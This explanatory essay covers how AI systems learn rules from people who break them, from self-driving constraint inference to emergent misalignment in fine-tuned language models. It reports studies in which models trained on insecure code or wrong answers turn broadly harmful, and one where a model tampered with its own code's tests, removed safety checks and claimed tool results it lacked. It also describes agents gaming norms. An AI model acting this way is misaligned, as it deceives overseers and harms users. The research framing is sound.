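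People who supervise cars may behave differently, since they also take over when they fear a crash. But if they too respond mainly to a lack of progress, their corrections will favour some violations. A supervisor would leave the car alone when it rolls through a quiet stop sign, because it keeps moving, but would press the accelerator when it waits at the empty junction. A developer who treats that as a correction would teach the car to roll through stop signs.

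## Learning a community's rules from members who break them

When a supervisor lets a car roll through a stop sign at a quiet junction, a developer learns something about what the supervisor wants, but not whether the other people there accept it.

Developers can program a car to follow the rules in the highway code, but drivers also expect things of each other that no highway code states. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who settle on a speed and a minimum gap to suit the traffic, the weather and social norms. A car has to learn such limits from people who mostly keep to them but sometimes don't. Nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers observe, so it is hard to check whether a method has learned them correctly. The benchmark therefore uses simulated experts trained to obey limits that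 the researchers chose.

### Looking for what nobody does

*Constraint inference* starts from what people are trying to achieve and looks for actions that would help but nobody takes. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. If drivers on some road want to arrive quickly but none exceeds 100 km/h, the road probably has a speed limit.

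Let C be a set of forbidden actions and ξ a path that somebody might take. The method gives the path a probability of

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

if it respects C, and 0 if it doesn't. R(ξ) is the path's reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that C allows. Forbidding attractive paths that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, so the paths people did take become more probable. The method chooses the constraint that raises their probability the most.

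Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method first learned what people wanted from recordings of the same walk without the obstacle. It then inferred from the detours that something was in the way, but it also marked three squares that the obstacle did not cover.

Nobody in that experiment walked through the obstacle, but people can break a rule. Suppose an AI assumes that drivers always obey a rule against rolling through a junction if there is one, and are otherwise equally likely to stop or roll through. If ten drivers in a row stop, the probability of this is 1 with the rule and (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, without it, which is strong evidence for the rule. But if the eleventh driver rolls through, the probability of the recordings under the rule falls to 0, and no number of later stops can raise it. This happens whether the eleventh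 driver was impatient, missed the sign or was following a police officer's signal.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and may otherwise learn a weaker one. For example, if 999 drivers keep to 60 km/h and one drives at 110, the strictest speed limit that fits the data is 110 km/h.

A *soft constraint* is less strict. It limits a policy's expected cost to a threshold ε, so it allows some violations if they are rare enough (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose each pass without a stop has a cost of 1. At the invented junction, where 660 of 1,000 drivers don't stop, ε has to be at least 0.66 to fit the data. The car would then learn that it must not drive through without stopping more than 66% of the time, which only describes how often the drivers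 already do so.

Another option is to tell the learner which demonstrations are worse. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from ranked groups of demonstrations, which can include violations of different severity. This should work at the junction if somebody ranks the 340 stops above the 620 deliberate violations, but the person ranking them must already know the rule and notice the officer.

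### Expecting most people to comply

People who move to a new town learn its customs without such a ranking, even though they see some residents break those customs. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) propose that a learner can do the same by assuming that the group shares a set of rules and that most members follow them while pursuing their own interests.

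The learner gives each candidate rule a probability of being in force. After each action it observes, it multiplies that probability by how likely the action would be if the rule were in force and everybody knew it. It does the same for the possibility that the rule is not in force, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. A violation lowers the rule's probability, but not to zero.

Suppose a learner starts 10% confident that drivers must stop at a certain junction. It expects 90% of drivers to stop if there is such a rule and 50% if there isn't. Each stop multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each driver who rolls through multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If nine of the first ten drivers stop, the learner's confidence rises to 82% despite the one violation.

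At the invented junction, about three of the first ten drivers would stop. The learner's confidence in the rule would fall to about 1 in 120,000 and keep falling with more traffic. With these figures, confidence rises in the long run only if at least 73% of drivers stop. The method treats a descriptive norm (what people do) as evidence of an injunctive norm (what people ought to do), which is reasonable where people mostly behave well but misleading elsewhere.

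A learner with better expectations could still detect a rule that most people break. Suppose it knows that only 10% of drivers would stop at a junction like this without a rule, and expects 40% to stop with one. The same three stops and seven violations would then raise its confidence that a rule exists from 10% to 29%. Stopping at an empty junction delays drivers without benefiting them, so even a minority stopping suggests that they have some reason other than self-interest. The learner could estimate the 10% stopping rate from similar junctions without signs. If it had to infer the rate from a theory of what drivers want, it would face all the difficulties of value inference again.

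Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world where agents gather apples and a nearby river gradually becomes polluted, which slows the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as not taking apples from other agents' territory and, for agents in the cleaner's role, cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer considered 68 possible rules and learned most of the five within 300 steps of watching the others, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps.

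But the newcomer also learned rules that didn't exist. After 75 steps, it was at least 95% confident in 25% of the real rules. Of all the rules it held with that much confidence, 47% were real. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. The newcomer had never seen an agent move in those conditions, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A self-driving car trained in a town without snow could similarly learn a false rule against driving on snow.

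The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and they often failed. The newcomer tended to treat these failures as evidence that no rule existed, and ended up only 40% confident of the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that better learners should distinguish unintentional failure to comply from the absence of a norm. A learner using their method would probably infer that there was no need to stop at a junction where a hedge hides the stop sign and most drivers miss it.

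### Fifty arbitrary rules

The apple-gathering agents never punished anyone, but a *sanction*, such as a fine, a honk or exclusion from a group, can turn a violation into evidence for a rule. If people shout at a driver who rolls through a stop sign, an onlooker can learn from that one incident that this is not accepted.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn a community's rules from members who break them. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, that has a hidden rule and five to nine other agents. When an agent breaks the rule, a red X visible to everyone appears on it for one step. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that a model could not already know them. For example, everyone must leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, or queue in a zigzag at the counter. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the rule and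 breaks it, so the newcomer can see others being sanctioned.

The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while doing its own tasks. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule, even though the shortest route would break it.

| Participant | Completed the task without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
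| Best human performance on each of 25 rules | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 did the best of the seven language models tested. It could find its way around, completing 95.7% of its goals, but it often broke the rule in doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, which suggests that the main difficulty was learning the rule rather than following it.

The human figure is based on the best performance on each rule, not the average. Fifty people tried two rules each, or about four people per rule. Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, and the figure does show this, but it covers only half of the rules. Comparing the best of several people with a model's average would also exaggerate the gap.

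The models learned mainly from sanctions on themselves. Their stated beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated belief was that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, other agents made 173 unsanctioned moves that broke this supposed rule, but the model revised its belief only when it was sanctioned itself. Those moves were direct evidence against the belief, whereas a single unpunished move often fits many possible rules and gives little reason to revise a belief.

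Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and on their own violations. Learning by watching matters for a self-driving car, because a car that learned only from its own sanctions would have to commit each violation before learning not to.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to only 13.7% at best, and its beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did.

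The experiment also left out much of what makes real conduct hard to interpret. The agents who broke the rule didn't know the rule, so they resemble the drivers who missed the stop sign more than those who ignored it. No agent had a good reason to break a rule. If one agent pushed another onto a forbidden square, the software did not sanction the agent that was pushed, whereas real onlookers might well blame the wrong person.

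### Copying habits along with the rule

People in a group also share habits that nobody enforces. For example, drivers in a town might all stop at stop signs and flash their lights to thank each other, but a newcomer only has to stop.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell the difference. In their experiment, a small model joins two others to discuss exam questions, and the discussion can help it answer more accurately. The other two follow one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a lightning bolt in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the discussions continue.

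A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to follow the rules, even with a leading model. The researchers then added a second step in which a language model studies earlier discussions and edits the newcomer's message to fit the rule. They tried several versions of this step, including one that only imitated the others' messages and one that compared accepted messages with rejected ones.

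These additions helped, but they also led newcomers to copy irrelevant habits. When the researchers gave the other models habits unrelated to the rule, the newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the newcomer also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. The sanctions reduced this copying somewhat, since versions that took rejected messages into account copied less.

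Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other models long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for an answer. Nearly all versions became much worse both at following the rule and at answering the questions. A newcomer that understood which behaviour the group enforced would have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model for the editing step, both measures fell by more than half. The researchers think the versions were still copying, because the drop was largest for those that had copied the most before. Children are more selective. Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a drawback, and even infants copy accidents less often than intended acts.

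*NormGym* reports a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of the rules perfectly and never mistook the habit for the rule. But these rules were already easy for it. With one of the two rules it no longer followed perfectly, it took the pauses as a sign of queueing and right of way. Claude Opus 5 had a similar problem without any added habits. Of the rules it stated in its final beliefs, 43% were extras that neither the task nor the hidden rule required.

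A driving model that copies in this way could follow a rule for the wrong reason. If careful drivers at a junction stop at the sign and also tend to pull over to the left, the model may learn both habits and treat them as equally important. Pulling over could be dangerous on a road with a cycle lane on the left.

### What fines and horns can teach

In both experiments, a sanction followed every violation immediately, and no one who complied received one. On real roads, most violations go unpunished. A speeding fine may arrive by post weeks later, and other drivers never see it.

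Even rare sanctions can be informative. Suppose a learner expects 10% of violations to draw a fine or a honk, and 1% of permitted acts to draw one by mistake. If it watches 100 drivers roll through a stop sign and sees ten of them sanctioned, the odds that rolling through is forbidden rise by a factor of nearly two million, even though every driver did it. Sanctions can therefore reveal a rule that most people break. Constraint inference cannot do this, and the Bayesian method can do it only if it has good expectations about how people would behave without the rule.

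The same calculation goes wrong if the police tolerate a violation. If they sanction none of the 100 drivers, the odds that a rule exists fall by a factor of about 14,000. Because British police tolerate mild speeding, a learner that relied on fines would probably estimate a 30 mph limit at around 35 mph.

| What the driver does | Permitted? | Possible sanction | What a learner could wrongly conclude |
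|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls through on purpose | No | A fine, if the police are there | Rolling is fine when the police are away |
| Misses the sign | No | The same fine | The driver meant to break the rule |
| Does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone | No | None | The limit is higher than 30 |
| Passes the sign on an officer's signal | Yes | None | Anybody may pass the sign |
| Crosses a solid line to avoid a child | Yes | A horn from an oncoming driver who can't see the child | Drivers must never cross the line |
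| Stops at the sign when the road is clear | Yes | A horn from the driver behind | Stopping is wrong |

The first two rows show that sanctions don't distinguish errors from deliberate violations. That doesn't matter to a learner that only needs to know what is permitted, since neither act is. But a developer who wants to find out what the drivers were trying to do will learn nothing from the fine. The last row shows that it matters who is responding, because the driver behind may represent the impatient drivers on that road but not the people crossing it.

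Sanctions alone also make it hard to tell whether drivers must always stop or only when the police are watching, because under either rule drivers will be fined only when the police are there. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and then accelerate again behave as if the speed limit applied only where it is enforced. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. A learner that responds only to the motive will learn to avoid fines. The PAVE agents, by contrast, scored the risk of getting caught separately from whether breaking the rule was legitimate.

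Punishing the learner directly has similar problems. Li and colleagues trained simple networks by trial and error, with a separate network for each rule. Without penalties, one type completed all its tasks on familiar layouts, but only 6.7% of the time without a violation. With penalties for violations and collisions, it completed only 10.7% of its tasks, and the share completed without a violation barely rose, to 8.0%. It spent more than half of its steps waiting, perhaps because standing still avoided penalties, but a car that did the same at a junction would block traffic.

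Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues that penalising forbidden acts doesn't guarantee what a system will learn, and describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games a norm instead of respecting its purpose, sometimes by creating the circumstances that make the norm inapplicable. For example, a car that may pass a stop sign when an officer waves it through might choose routes past roadworks to stop less often.

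Unlike the red X and "No response.", real traffic fines name the offence. GPT-5.6 Sol improved when told the rule, which suggests that naming the offence could help a great deal. A fine doesn't state the exceptions to the rule, but appeals sometimes do, because the driver gives a reason and an official accepts or rejects it. Successful appeals would therefore be a useful source of justified deviations, although drivers can invent reasons, and the appeals would leave out drivers who had a good reason and were never fined.

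## How language models generalise from wrong examples

The newcomers in *NormGym* could see which acts drew a sanction, but developers usually train language models on examples without any such signal. Developers *fine-tune* a language model by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This is usually behavioural cloning, because the model learns to give each recorded answer a higher probability after its prompt. If the recorded answers are wrong, the model will learn to give wrong answers to similar questions, much as a driving policy learns to roll through stop signs.

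Training on wrong examples may also change how a language model answers unrelated questions, and these changes give some evidence of what it learned. If the model learned to make errors, it should get worse at the task but remain well-meaning elsewhere. If it learned to engage in wrongdoing, it might behave badly in general. If it learned that the behaviour was acceptable in a particular context, the behaviour should appear only in that context.

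*Emergent misalignment* is general bad behaviour that follows narrow training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour caused by fine-tuning. The increase must not come from a loss of ability, and both the prompts and the content of the responses must fall outside the training subject. More bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice therefore doesn't count.

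Most studies have another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. Studies commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, the scoring model and the thresholds, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same overall rate can differ a lot in which behaviours, such as deception or discrimination, have increased.

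### Insecure code for a security class

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, unasked and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

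Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, one with the same requests but secure code, and another with the same insecure code but requests that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching students about security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the usual questions. The researchers hypothesised that a request for code to use in a class explains why the code is insecure, without any need to assume malice.

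This is the closest test so far of how a language model learns from a justified deviation. The assistant's code was identical and only the reason for it differed. Similarly, the ten drivers who followed the officer's signal passed the same sign as the 620 who rolled through. The prompt also included the reason, so the model was like a car whose recordings include the officer.

However, the reason did not remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the class version and put the usual questions inside a prompt that resembled a request for teaching materials. The average rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. When asked about gender roles, for example, one model said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt, so the prompt alone did not cause the increase. For GPT-4o, the rate was only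 0.3%.

GPT-4.1 learned some general bad behaviour that appeared in classroom-like contexts, when ideally it would have learned only to write insecure code for people who teach security. It is as if a self-driving car that had learned to pass a stop sign on an officer's signal also began to tailgate whenever an officer was present.

### Wrong answers that the model does not believe

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong answers to school mathematics problems, which are mostly harmless, cause emergent misalignment as insecure code does, which can harm somebody. They had a language model write wrong solutions and then rewrite them three times to be more wrong. Another model rated every solution for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the solutions into five levels. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution has a small multiplication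 error and ends in 110. One at the highest level contains two misread figures and a contradiction, and ends in 240.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately and asked each resulting model unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest level to over 60% with the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. Training on trivia, cooking and the rules of sports produced the same pattern. In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the original model had assigned the training answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones.

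That result alone can't separate the effect of the model's disbelief from the effect of the answers being wrong, because the most absurd answers were also the furthest from the truth. In a second experiment, the researchers used the same false claims in two sets of answers. They chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as that Britain voted to leave the European Union, and had both sets assert the opposite. For one set, they told the model to answer according to the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so any difference in the results had to come from the answers themselves.

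The coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers also measured how far each model still held the original fact to be true after training. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores how true a statement appears to it:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

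Among the models told to assert the false claim, the correlation between this measure and misalignment was .96, although the model trained on a false fact about Pluto was more misaligned than the measure predicted.

Training a model on answers it disbelieves may resemble training it to lie. A model that has come to believe the false fact is more like an honest person who is misinformed. In Reason's terms, that person makes a mistake, because they say what they meant to say but their belief is wrong. This interpretation would explain why mildly wrong arithmetic does little damage. It could pass for an honest slip, whereas the most absurd solutions could not, because nobody who could do the sum would reach them by accident.

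The experiments don't establish this, because the two sets of answers also differed in wording, which might have contributed. A program that only counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time. The researchers had also prompted a model to produce every wrong answer, so they had no naturally occurring errors for comparison. Emergent misalignment doesn't require false answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused it with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

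After training on wrong answers, models rate themselves in a way that fits wrongdoing better than error. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' harmfulness averaged 0.71, compared with 0.39 after training on insecure code and 0.07 before either kind of training. These scores count only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. The models trained on trivia also rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. That rating would be unlikely if they had learned only to be bad at trivia, although a general tendency to say harmful-sounding things could also produce it. Further training on correct trivia answers lowered harmfulness only to 0.43.

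### Which kind of person would answer like this?

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the characters that a language model learns to imitate from its original training text. Some of these characters are malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because strengthening them makes the training examples more probable. The model therefore also shows more of those characters' other habits.

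A calculation with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose 5% of a careful programmer's code is insecure, compared with 95% of a saboteur's. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds in favour of the saboteur by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and ten of them multiply the odds by about six trillion. Each secure example divides the odds by 19, so a dataset with 5% insecure code strongly favours the careful programmer. If a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the example favours neither. This would explain why the class version did so little damage, although fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out the calculation.

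Wang and colleagues supported their explanation by breaking down GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. After some of OpenAI's reasoning models were rewarded for bad answers, the phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning they wrote out before answering.

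The study also found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. This fits poorly with *Knowingly Wrong*, since one would expect a model to disbelieve obvious falsehoods more. Scoring may partly explain the result, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the judge classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. Subtly bad health advice may also look more like deliberate deception than a cartoonish answer does.

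In a study by Wang and colleagues, cheating, a deliberate violation, had a narrower effect. It spread to related kinds of dishonesty but not to general malice. The model had learned to tamper with the tests of its own code about 80% of the time. None of its answers to the main questions were misaligned, but it removed safety checks more often and was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have.

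### Errors that people really made

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a language model. The most relevant evidence on human records is in an appendix to the OpenAI study, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 insecure functions from public software projects, 5,039 poor human answers to mathematics questions, and a smaller set of unsuitable questions and answers. Most of the insecure functions were probably errors, since the programmers presumably hadn't meant to leave security holes.

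Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever of these datasets they were trained on. The toxic persona feature was hardly active. Faulty human data produced only slightly more misalignment than good human data, and not consistently. These results are encouraging for developers who train on ordinary human work, and they are what we would expect if language models treated human errors as errors.

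Another possible explanation is that the models that passed the coherence check had learned little from the human writing, since training on it made models incoherent after as few as five to ten steps. GPT-4o was then used to make minimal edits to four of the datasets, and models trained on the edited versions were more coherent and less misaligned. This makes it less likely that incoherence hid a strong effect, but Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, especially if the data are more clearly malicious.

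### Similar questions, similar behaviour

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that there is no need for an evil character. In their account, misaligned behaviour spreads to questions that the model represents as similar to the training data. They recorded the original model's internal activity h(x) for each test question x and calculated its distance from the average activity μ for the training prompts:

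d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had another model rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to 822 questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. For models without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

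The form of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. When they instead told the original models to be evil, distance no longer predicted harmfulness on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona.

The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and used each model's best-performing layer. With the three advice datasets, open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the training data.

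Similarity to the training data explains where the behaviour appears better than it explains which behaviour the model learns. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets had the same prompts, so any test question was equally similar to both, yet only the insecure code made the models misaligned. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could learn a malicious character and adopt it mostly in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something like this when they describe "conditional personas", and it would fit GPT-4.1's behaviour after training on code for a security class.

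### Giving the model a reason

If a reason in the prompt limits the damage from faulty examples, developers can add one themselves. Tan and colleagues call this *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour, and removes the instruction when people use the model. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often still in capitals.

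Tan and colleagues tried several instructions with the insecure code. The table adds Betley and colleagues' class version for comparison.

| What the training prompt states | What this implies about the insecure code | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fault | No explanation | Substantial |
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Wrongdoing | Greatly reduced |
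| The assistant's code often has a subtle error | Error | Greatly reduced |
| Users often ask the assistant for code | No explanation | Not reduced |
| The user needs insecure code for a class | Acceptable in context | Near zero |

Describing the code as an error, as wrongdoing or as acceptable reduced the misalignment in each case. The description seems to work as long as it leads the model to expect the insecure code, even if it is false or doesn't excuse the act. Tan and colleagues propose that training on an example the model already expects puts less pressure on the model as a whole to change. If the model gives the insecure code a probability of 1%, the behavioural cloning penalty, −log π(a | s), is about 4.6. If the description raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to about 0.7, which leaves less for training to correct.

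After inoculation prompting, the behaviour can still return in contexts similar to those used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, and it then gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when the model represents them as more similar to the training instruction, which fits Li and colleagues' account.

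Some kinds of training reduce this problem. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the exact training instruction when they tested GPT-4.1. The model gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers, and 11.6% after learning from its own. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 with the written reasoning behind each wrong answer, which could state, for instance, that the user wanted a wrong answer, lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. They also report that Anthropic found a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment in its own trial-and-error training, and has begun to use the method for Claude.

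### When most of the examples are good

Real records of human work usually contain far more good examples than bad ones, which makes misalignment less likely. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before the model's answers to the usual test questions showed anything wrong. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that 1% of misaligned examples was enough to make a model more dishonest.

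Good examples in the training data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user reported being bored on a fishing trip. Human errors also cluster in particular contexts, so a developer who trains a model on human work should test it in the contexts where people often went wrong. The recipes were deliberately harmful, though, and nobody has shown that clustered honest errors have the same effect.

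Removing the bad examples is hard, as it was with driving demonstrations. Two filters that look for harmful content flagged at most about 2% of the false-fact answers in *Knowingly Wrong*. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the training documents that seemed most responsible for seven unwanted behaviours. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing documents at random. The paper instead proposes keeping the prompt and replacing the bad answer with a correct one, which requires somebody who knows the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues could still bring out a little misalignment with a coding prompt after 10,000 examples of harmless conversation.

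Adding a reason takes less knowledge, because the developer only has to recognise which acts depart from the rule. At the invented junction, a developer could label all 660 passes without a stop "an officer is waving traffic on", though this would be false for 650 of them. A model that learned exactly this pattern would still drive on for an officer and stop otherwise, because every pass without the label is a stop. The label "the driver is in a hurry" would be true far more often, but it would teach the car to roll through whenever its passenger was late. The officer label also has a drawback, because the 30 drivers who missed the sign at 40 km/h would become examples of how to pass an officer. If a driving model generalised as loosely as GPT-4.1 did, the car might also drive through when a pedestrian waved to a friend.
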